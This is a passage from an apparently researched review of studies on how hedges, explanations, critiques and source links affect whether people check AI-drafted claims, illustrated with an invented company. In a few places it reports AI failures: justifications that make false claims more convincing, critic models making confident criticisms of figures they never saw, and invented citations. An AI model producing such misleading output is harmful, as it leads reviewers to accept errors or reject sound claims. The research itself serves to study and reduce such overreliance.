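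This explanation does not account for the red bar in the whole-answer display, which gave no reasons or evidence, just like the car buyers' red numbers, but did not make people open more links. Many participants may already have been checking as much as they were willing to, since the group without scores opened a link for more than half of the questions. Several said they knew from experience that language models make mistakes. An analyst who is already suspicious may therefore gain little from a mark without reasons and could lose more from a display that makes the source seem unnecessary. Villavicencio and colleagues could have tested this idea more directly with a step-level display that showed the scores without the arguments.

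## Warnings in words, from hedges to explanations of error

A warning in words can give the reason for a doubt, which a colour or a percentage cannot. But many warnings give no reason, and some of the text that software attaches to a claim gives reasons to believe it. Suppose a model's draft report on an invented company, Brightwater, includes the sentence "Demand for Brightwater's pumps grew by 12% last year." The company's annual report reads "Revenue rose 12%, including sales from Melby Valves, acquired in April." A trade bulletin reads "Brightwater's pump orders were flat." The software could add any of these texts to the draft.

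| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems that demand for Brightwater's pumps grew by 12% last year." |
| Justification | "The annual report gives revenue growth of 12%, and revenue rises when customers want more of a product." |
| Error explanation | "The 12% is growth in revenue and includes Melby Valves, which Brightwater bought in April. The trade bulletin describes pump orders as flat." |

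The hedge doesn't show the reader where to look. The justification makes a false claim more convincing by citing a real figure from a real document. The error explanation names two facts that the reader can look up. People call both justifications and error explanations "explanations", but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### Hedges and accuracy

Later studies of hedges usually start from an experiment with 404 people in the United States. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked them eight yes-or-no medical questions. (This is a different team from the one that tested reference checkers.) One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers with links to sources. These answers were based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

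One of these three groups saw plain answers. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with plain answers.

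| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Reported searching the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by about nine percentage points, but people without any AI did at least as well. The hedges mostly undid the harm from a system that was wrong half the time. They might help less, or even do harm, with a system that was nearly always right.

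Random hedges may have helped by prompting people to check other sources, since they could not have helped by marking the wrong answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Yet their accuracy was almost the same on both, at 75.7% and 73.6%.

The results for wrong AI answers suggest why. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 52.0% of the time if its answer was hedged and 43.6% if it was not. The group that saw only plain answers got it right 33.0% of the time. First-person hedges seem to have made people more sceptical of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, which is the opposite of the implied truth effect. Impersonal hedges did not have this wider effect, since people in that group got the question right 32.8% of the time when the wrong answer was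 unhedged. These figures come from separate exploratory analyses, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Hedges don't include a reason, so readers have to guess one. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, and a reader who takes a hedge for legal boilerplate has little reason to check anything. Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the limits of the AI (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges). Readers who blame the AI rather than a hard question have reason to doubt all its answers.

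The software logs do not show that hedges led people to open the linked sources. The click rates in the three AI groups did not differ significantly, and in the first-person group the estimated rate was slightly lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones. Participants said they used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but the logs show clicks for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

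### Hedges that follow the model's confidence

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong claims. But models' own hedges do not reliably track how certain the model is, according to research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a related "discrimination gap", in which a model's internal signals may separate right answers from wrong ones better than its readers can. Software could try to close this gap by choosing hedges based on the model's internal confidence. UC Irvine (2025) describes a 40-question experiment that tried this, with low confidence producing the wording "I am not sure the answer is A".

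A puzzle experiment with 210 people shows more clearly how much the placement of hedges matters. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed participants recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model picked one and placed it. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the model's message whether it had chosen the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones.

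The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message and a hedge to messages about wrong placements. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers already knew which placements were wrong, so no drafting tool could place hedges this well. When they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors, people followed the hedges but did not make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

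The results of the two experiments seem to conflict, since random hedges improved accuracy on the medical questions while slightly informative ones did not help with the puzzle. This may be because the medical participants could search the web, whereas the puzzle participants had only the message. Even a hedge that carries little information can help by prompting people to check the evidence.

An analyst with access to the sources is closer to the medical participants in this respect. But those participants saw only eight answers, four of them hedged. An analyst who found 100 hedges in a report with 200 claims might soon ignore them, as people do with frequent false alarms.

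In intelligence reports, replacing "I'm not sure" with a more exact phrase would also make it unclear whose judgement the phrase expresses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers, and ICD 203 assigns a range of probabilities to each term in its vocabulary. But if software wrote "it is likely that the ship docked on Tuesday", the reader could not tell whether "likely" was the source's judgement about the ship or the software's judgement about the draft.

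### The Seoul pilot

Sohn, Hong and Park of Seoul National University tested whether hedges make people open a source when the citation may be irrelevant. Their pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, had only six participants. They received quiz questions with answers from a chatbot, half of them wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each had a citation that either supported it or led to a working but unrelated page. Participants could click a "View Source" button but could not search the web.

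Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they accepted about 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. In the medical experiment, hedges had no clear effect on clicks, perhaps because participants with doubts could search the web instead.

With six participants, one or two unusual people could have produced much of this difference. Sohn and colleagues also suggest that hedges reduce acceptance more when the citation is unrelated, but the evidence is a difference of two answers. With 60 answers in each combination of hedge and citation, hedging lowered the number accepted by six when the citation was unrelated and by four when it matched.

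Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants did not open the sources, they accepted nearly all the answers with unrelated citations but only about 62% of those with matching citations. Participants should not have been able to tell these answers apart without opening the sources.

The pilot measured whether people opened sources and accepted answers, but did not report how many final answers were correct. An answer with an unrelated citation could still be right, so rejecting it was not always correct.

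### Justifications

Justifications help when the model is right and can hurt when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an assistant for people who check facts. When the assistant showed its judgement with evidence and reasoning, people were correct about 85% of the time on the cases it got right, but they did worse on the cases it got wrong than people without assistance. Showing two outputs with contrasting judgements seemed to reduce this harm.

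In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not significantly raise it on questions the model had answered wrongly. The model had low confidence on all of these questions, which are the ones a designer would most want a human to check.

A justification for the Brightwater sentence would draw on the annual report and could leave out the trade bulletin. A 2025 experiment compared justifications with source lists and found less overreliance when answers listed sources. Another approach is to keep the explanation but have it cover the evidence on both sides.

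### How CLUE explains a model's uncertainty

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a system that traces a model's uncertainty to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. It takes a claim and two or three evidence passages, such as the Brightwater sentence, the annual report and the trade bulletin.

CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty. The model assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE then computes the entropy of these probabilities with the formula used for semantic entropy, replacing groups of answers with verdicts. If the probabilities for the Brightwater sentence were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy would be 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three verdicts.

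CLUE then looks for pairs of phrases that influenced the verdict, comparing the claim with each passage and the passages with each other. It finds these pairs using the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on one token when processing another. A clustering algorithm groups strongly connected tokens into phrases, and a language model labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. For example, "grew by 12%" in the draft agrees with "rose 12%" in the annual report, while "demand for Brightwater's pumps grew" disagrees with "pump orders were flat".

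Finally, CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt, and the model generates a verdict and an explanation of how those pairs affect its certainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards the chosen phrases by reducing the weight of all other tokens to 1% of normal in 100 of its attention components.

CLUE describes why the model is uncertain, including reasons to believe the claim as well as reasons to doubt it, so its output is not quite an error explanation. Like a probe, it needs access to the model's internal workings. It also covers only uncertainty that comes from the evidence it is given. If a draft mentioned a locked hold that no document described, CLUE might find no conflicting phrases.

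### Whether the explanation is faithful

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do their task. It can have one of these qualities without the others.

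To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text and recorded how much the model's entropy changed. They also recorded whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention words that changed the uncertainty a lot more often than words that barely mattered. The score is a correlation:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

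M₁ is the average change in entropy when the explanation mentions the word, and M₀ is the average when it does not. The standard deviation of the changes is s, and n₁, n₀ and n are the numbers of cases with a mention, without one and in total.

The team tested three open models on two sets of claims. When they simply prompted a model to explain its uncertainty, the score was negative for all six combinations of model and claim set, from −0.13 to −0.03, which means the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. CLUE with steering scored between 0.02 and 0.10, and four of its six scores were significantly above zero.

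CLUE is therefore better than plain prompting, but its explanations are only weakly linked to the model's uncertainty. If explanations mentioned the inserted word half the time, a score of 0.10 would mean M₁ and M₀ differed by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The explanations also often didn't match the phrases CLUE had selected. On health claims, the best model with steering mentioned 44% of the selected pairs, and 53% of the pairs it mentioned were not among those selected.

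Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from plain prompting and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. These percentages apparently combine both versions, which supplied two of the three explanations, so random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. Sun and colleagues did not compare CLUE with hedges or numbers, or test whether it helped anyone find errors.

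Faithfulness matters less to an analyst than to someone studying the model. Suppose a model was uncertain about the Brightwater sentence only because of an unusual word, but its explanation cited the purchase of Melby Valves. The explanation would be unfaithful but would still help the analyst find a real error. A faithful explanation could be useless if the model's uncertainty came from a misreading.

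### What explanations add to a verdict and a number

Members of the same team then tested CLUE's explanations on readers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people examine eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

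One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which the researchers had generated with CLUE and lightly edited. Another saw a justification of the verdict. The third saw text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| Measure | Uncertainty explanation | Justification | Verdict and number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
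| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated the explanation's helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. People found both kinds more helpful than the repeated verdict, but were much less likely to open all the evidence.

The fall from 83% to 55% probably exaggerates the loss of checking, because someone who skipped just one document no longer counted as opening all of them. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence, and people reported using it in a similar share of decisions in all three groups (65% to 71%). Some may have needed fewer documents because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to the evidence make inconsistencies easier to notice, and one participant described spotting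 errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

The uncertainty explanations could also be confusing. One claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. CLUE's explanation counted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim. In the source, those words are part of a sentence denying that a professor had said this, but CLUE left out the denial. A reader who trusted the explanation without opening the evidence would think the source partly supported the claim.

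The experiment does not show how well explanations help people find errors, because participants who chose to do more research did not have to identify what was wrong. The researchers also designed the task to direct attention to the AI, since people in early trials had concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the explanations. An analyst with a short source to read might do the same.

### Model-written critiques

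CLUE explains a model's own uncertainty. A designer could instead prompt a model to act as a critic and list the problems in a finished text. To test such critics, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

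The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This suggests that systems may also miss dropped caveats, which likewise leave no visible error in the text. A critic that compared a report with its sources might do better, since the source would contain the missing caveat.

Litvak did not count how many false problems the systems raised. Combining several critics finds more errors but also collects more false problems, so the 93 errors might be mixed in with a much larger number of baseless complaints. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), for example, reports that models given only the text of scientific papers sometimes made confident, specific criticisms of figures they had not seen.

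A critic reviewing a report might write "The company restated its revenue on page 48" when page 48 contains no restatement. The reader may then delete a correct claim unless they spend a few minutes checking the page.

Experts do not reliably catch a critic's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct output. Assessing a video is a matter of judgement, though, and a false criticism may be easier to refute when a document can settle the question.

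The best evidence that specific doubts help people comes from U-Lens, whose explanations describe what might be wrong with a passage, such as a confused location, and suggest how to check it. Mei and colleagues found that after opening a Wikipedia page, people took an average of 178 seconds to record a judgement with U-Lens and 247 seconds with simple sentence labels. Ten of the 18 participants said the descriptions helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a page.

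Participants also wrote better notes for the colleague who would receive the text (3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8), but the reasons they gave for individual judgements were not significantly better. U-Lens seems to have helped people find and organise their checks more than it helped them interpret the evidence. Eight participants complained that its descriptions were too long or repetitive.

### When an explanation replaces the check

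An explanation can affect both whether readers open a source and whether they find the error once they do. Suppose that when a wrong claim has a flag with no explanation, readers open the source 60% of the time and then find the error 40% of the time, so they find 24% of the flagged errors. If adding an explanation satisfies some readers and the share of sources opened falls to 40%, those who still look must find the error 60% of the time to find as many.

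The evidence for these two effects comes from different experiments. Warren and colleagues found that people opened fewer documents when they had explanations, and Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar drop when a diagram set out arguments for and against an answer. U-Lens made checks faster and better directed, but the experiment fixed the number of checks, so the explanations could not reduce it. The gain in accuracy with U-Lens was not statistically significant, and even if it were real, it would not make up for a one-third drop in checking like the one in the example.

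An inaccurate explanation can still seem sufficient. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed model output relied heavily on the output's length, formality and number of citations. A long error explanation that cites several sources could therefore persuade a reader to reject a sound claim without opening any of the sources.

Specific explanations can also lead readers who do check to miss other errors. Suppose the software warns only that the 12% may include Melby Valves. The analyst opens the annual report, finds that growth without Melby was still 11%, and corrects the number. The sentence is still wrong about demand for pumps, because pump orders were flat. A flag with no explanation might have led the analyst to question the whole sentence.

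Wording a flag as a question could reduce the temptation to skip the check. "The 12% includes Melby Valves" gives the reader an answer, while "Does the 12% include Melby Valves? See the revenue note in the annual report" gives only a question and a place to look, so the reader must open the document to correct the claim. The question would also do less harm if the detector were wrong, because it asserts nothing about Brightwater's sales. However, a reader with no time to check would learn little more from it than from a hedge. Neither Warren and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues compared these two kinds of wording.

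## Whether one-click links lead readers to open the source

A flag worded as a question, such as "Does the 12% include Melby Valves?", is useful only if the reader checks the annual report for the answer. Designers add source links to make that easy, but most people don't open most links, and a link can increase a reader's trust in a claim even if the reader never opens it.

### How software builds a link

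In *SummShaper*, Harrison, Evans and colleagues describe a simple way to link summaries to their sources, which they built into a tool called SumSifter in 2024. The software splits a source document into chunks and numbers every sentence. It puts the numbered text into the model's prompt, with an instruction to cite the supporting sentences by number in the summary. The interface turns each cited number into a link. When an analyst clicks one, the document beside the summary scrolls to center the cited sentence, and a line appears between the two passages.

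Suppose the sentence about revenue and Melby Valves is number 412 in Brightwater's annual report. The model generates the number the same way it generates words, so it might produce 421 instead. The link would still work, but it would lead to a sentence about office rents.

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores how closely each of the model's quotations matches the source. An exact match scores 1, a quotation with paraphrased or missing words scores between 0.4 and 1, and one that shares only scattered keywords with the source scores below 0.4. The software underlines the quotation in green if the score is at least 0.8, in yellow if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and in red if it is lower. Clicking the quotation opens the document at the matching words. As with any quote matching, a green underline does not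 show that the quotation supports the claim.

### Whole documents and exact passages

Commercial tools have typically linked to a whole web page, which the reader must then search for the relevant part. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) points out that a numbered citation rarely conveys what evidence the source contains, so readers must decide whether to click without knowing what they will find. It proposes showing readers an excerpt first, then letting them jump to the highlighted passage in the document. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes Traceable Texts, an interface that links individual phrases in a summary to the corresponding phrases in the source.

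Readers seem to want this kind of help. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, a separate project from the test of CLUE's explanations. The users tended to prefer excerpts to bare links, and one said they probably skip the sources when in a rush. Checking takes effort even for people who do it regularly. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 reviewers of scholarly papers, and 47.3% said verifying citations took substantial mental effort.

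When checks take less time, more claims are worth checking. If a link to the exact passage cut the five-minute check in the earlier example to 20 seconds, a claim would be worth checking at about a 0.3% chance of error instead of 4%, and an analyst could reasonably check almost every claim.

That calculation assumes the faster check is just as good. A reader who lands on one highlighted sentence may miss a correction two pages later. Even a link to the whole document usually leads only to evidence the model used to support its claim. The trade bulletin that describes Brightwater's pump orders as flat contradicts the draft, so the model would be unlikely to cite it.

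### Broken, irrelevant and partly supportive links

Readers can't tell whether a link leads to a missing page, an irrelevant passage or partial support until they click it. Invented links are now the least common of these problems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 1–2% of the citations in the chatbot answers it examined were hallucinated.

Links to partial support are much more common, making up nearly half of the real citations in the audit of biomedical answers described earlier. A hurried reader can easily mistake partial support for full support. Sentence 412, for example, contains the figure 12% and the word "rose", so it looks like a match for the claim about demand.

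The number of links is a poor guide to their quality or to the accuracy of the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its answers, the lowest rate among the models tested, but was 93.7% accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% and was 85.0% accurate.

### Coloured, clickable quotations

Xu and colleagues tested their tool on 26 creative professionals, including documentary makers, journalists and game designers. Participants used an AI assistant to develop climate-related stories from a library of 162 research documents, spending 20 minutes with each of two versions of the tool. Both versions had numbered badges that showed source details on hover and opened the document when clicked. One version also had the coloured, clickable quotations.

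The table gives averages per person. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Measure | Badges only | Badges and coloured quotations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations | 3.46 | 21.35 | <.001 |
| Source views | 1.77 | 2.58 | .256 |
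| Views shorter than 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | .040 |
| Views of 30 seconds or longer | 0.62 | 1.31 | .069 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | .036 |

The sixfold rise in hovers is less impressive because it came entirely from underlines, which only the version with coloured quotations had. Underlines drew 525 of that version's 555 hovers (94.6%). The other 30 were on badges, about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.5 in the version with badges only. Some hovers may also have been accidental, since people move the mouse as they read.

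The colours do seem to have drawn attention to the low-scoring quotations, though. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds, low-scoring quotations received 3.2 hovers each and high-scoring ones 0.9, but hovering did not open the source.

The evidence that people opened more sources is weak. The average number of source views per person rose by less than one, which could easily be chance, although the number of people who opened any source rose from 11 to 17.

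The significant rise in brief views is hard to interpret. A brief view could be a complete check, since a link to the exact passage may let someone confirm a quotation in ten seconds, or it could be a glance at some highlighted words. The figures are also inconsistent. Brief and long views should add up to all views, and with coloured quotations they roughly do (2.62 compared with 2.58). With badges only, they add up to 0.97, but the total is 1.77. If the missing 0.80 views were all brief, people with badges only made 1.15 brief views each, almost as many as the 1.31 with coloured quotations.

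Xu and colleagues checked the software's flags afterwards. The software had marked 84 of the model's 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and 79 of those were wrong, a precision of 94%. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. Most detectors are far less precise on long, sourced text. The study did not measure whether participants found the wrong quotations.

The researchers reviewed only the flagged quotations, so the share of errors the software caught is unknown. It would be 86% if 1% of the 1,256 unflagged (green) quotations were wrong, and 39% if 10% were wrong.

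The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the better links, because both changed together. A three-dimensional map of the documents was new as well, but only six people clicked on it, so it probably made little difference.

### SumSifter's test with analysts

Harrison and colleagues ran a study of SumSifter at a summer conference of the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University. Five analysts examined five summaries with links to their sources and wrote comments. The researchers had planted two false statements in each of three summaries. One false statement claimed that a research program would develop an AI that could predict geopolitical events with 90% accuracy.

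The analysts noticed invented statements in many instances, and one complained of citations that led to irrelevant or redundant text. But Harrison and colleagues do not report how many of the six planted statements each analyst found or how often the analysts clicked the links. They also had no comparison group without links. The study shows that researchers can test links on analysts this way, but not that the links helped.

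One analyst liked comparing a summary sentence with its source but found the links distracting while reading. Another found it hard to tell which of several sources supported which part of a sentence, and suggested letting analysts click a sentence to request its source. This would remove the distracting links, but analysts would probably request sources only for sentences they already doubted.

### Sources compared with justifications

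*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on how sources affect decisions. The team included some of the researchers who had tested hedges on medical questions. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. The answers came alone, with a supporting explanation, with three source links, or with both. All the links led to real, relevant pages.

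| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Justification | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Justification and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Justifications made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points without reducing agreement with right ones. Adding a justification to the sources, as chatbots usually do, undid most of that benefit.

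The better display depends on how often the model is right. If 95% of the claims in a draft were right, readers who behaved like these participants would judge about 77% of claims correctly with justifications and sources, and about 71% with sources alone. But with justifications they would also accept more of the errors, which the analyst is supposed to catch.

Participants opened at least one source for only 25.8% of the answers that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened at least one every time. They clicked no more often when the answer was wrong. They clicked slightly less often when the answer also included a justification. That difference was not quite significant, but clicking also dropped with the step-level diagram in the medical study.

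Clicking may not explain the whole benefit of sources. People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they had opened a source, 24.2% when they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% when they had no sources. The page addresses may have given a clue to some who didn't click. However, these groups are not strictly comparable, because participants chose whether to click and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

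People probably click more links when they are being observed. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and the click rate was 63.8%. The later participants worked alone online.

### How often people click in ordinary use

The rate is far lower in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let software record it. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary at the top of the results. People clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview.

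The true rate for cited sources may be a little higher because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. The study is also observational, so it cannot show that the overviews caused the drop in ordinary clicks, although the drop remained after the researchers controlled for the query's length and form. Most importantly, someone searching for a recipe has no duty to check it, so the 1% figure is a better guide to what people do with links by default than to what an analyst would do.

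In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, a task closer to an analyst's, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. With 12 students these rates are rough, but they suggest that asking people to judge accuracy is not enough to make them open the sources.

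People's own accounts suggest more checking than click records do. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified answers, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. Some of this gap may be exaggeration, since participants in the medical hedge experiment reported using linked sources about twice as often as they clicked them. But people can also leave nearly all links unopened and truthfully say that they sometimes check.

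Layout affects what people do with citations. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot and had to cite at least four sources. The study compared four ways of displaying each source's title, website and a snippet. The chatbot showed about 26 citations per person in every layout.

| Where the source details appeared | Hovers | Sources opened | Time reading sources |
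|---|---|---|---|
| In a list that starts closed | 23.7 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| In a card, when the mouse is over the citation | 22.8 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| In a list below the answer | 36.1 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| In a sidebar, level with the citation | 41.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People hovered often but opened few sources in every layout. They opened the most with the closed list, which hid the details at first, and the fewest when a card appeared under the mouse. The card's snippet may have satisfied some people, much as justifications seem to satisfy readers who might otherwise check. The sidebar drew the most hovers, so a designer who counted hovers instead of opened sources would choose it over the closed list.

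Hovers are also not equivalent across studies. In He and Liu's experiment, a hover could show a snippet of the source's text, so it could be a limited form of verification. In some other studies, it showed only a web address or file name.

### Trust in unopened citations

Links could do harm by making a claim more convincing to people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

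Participants checked the citations, by hovering over the number to see the web address, on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

People who checked tended to trust the answer less. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. A glance at an irrelevant address may have cancelled the trust gained from having citations. People may also have checked because they already had doubts, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

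Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect in a larger experiment with 4,927 people, who rated AI-generated answers to nine search queries. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was significant for three of the nine topics, including inflation policy and the replacement of jobs by AI, but not for others such as gun control and vaccines.

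Li and Aral's experiment also found that colouring text by the model's certainty lowered trust, clicks and reading time. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found more trust and more hovers with coloured underlines. But those underlines showed whether a quotation matched a document and linked to it, while Li and Aral's colours showed only how certain the model was.

Warren and colleagues found much weaker effects of sources. They showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose, with source icons, a confidence indicator, both or neither. Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between any of the displays. Source icons produced more trust than confidence percentages did, but the difference was small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The icons in a screenshot may have been less persuasive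 than working links, and each person saw only one answer.

One interviewee suggested why an unopened link might be persuasive: "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A reader who thinks this way treats the link as proof that someone has already checked the claim, and readers may treat the absence of a flag the same way.

Sources can increase trust without increasing overreliance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources raised people's confidence in their own answers and their ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, even when Theta was wrong. Yet people agreed with fewer of Theta's wrong answers when it gave sources. From the ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that the sources did harm.

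Whether links reduce overreliance depends on how often readers open them and how much the links persuade readers who don't. Suppose readers accept 70% of wrong claims without links, and would accept 75% with links if nobody opened them. If readers open the source for a share o of wrong claims and then find the error with probability d, they accept 0.75 × (1 − o·d) of wrong claims. This is below 70% only if o·d is greater than about 0.067. If readers find the error half the time when they open a source, they must open the source for more than about 13% of wrong claims for links to reduce overreliance. The students who were judging accuracy clicked about 12% of the references in the best case.

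## Whether readers who open a source find the error

Readers often open a source and still accept the error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional model Theta, people who had opened at least one source for a wrong answer still accepted it 63% of the time. On average, people spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked a source and one minute when they did not. Participants did better in the team's smaller think-aloud study, where they checked sources for 11 of ChatGPT's wrong answers and got 7 of those questions right, though a researcher was watching.

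### One check, step by step

Suppose the draft report on Brightwater contains this sentence: "Tests show that the M2 pump 'cut energy use by 33%', so utilities that install it will cut their energy bills by a third." A link opens a test report with the quoted words highlighted in this paragraph: "In a two-week trial at one pumping station in May 2023, the M2 cut energy use by 33%. Brightwater's engineers, who ran the trial, believe other stations may see similar savings."

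The reader first has to isolate the claim. This sentence contains two claims, a test result and a forecast about bills, and the quotation directly supports only the test result. Even experts can struggle with unclear claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether cited excerpts supported 80 claims from machine-written reports, and they often found one system's claims confusing. Without that system, agreement between the researchers and a model judge on whether a claim had full support rose to 75%. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient.

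Next, the reader finds the relevant passage, which may be longer than the highlighted words. Here the reader needs at least the whole paragraph and should also look for a section on the trial's limits. The reader then compares the claim with the passage.

| | Draft | Test report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Utilities' energy bills | Energy use at one station for two weeks |
| Date | None given | May 2023 |
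| Attribution | "Tests" | A trial by Brightwater's own engineers |
| Certainty | "will" | "may" |

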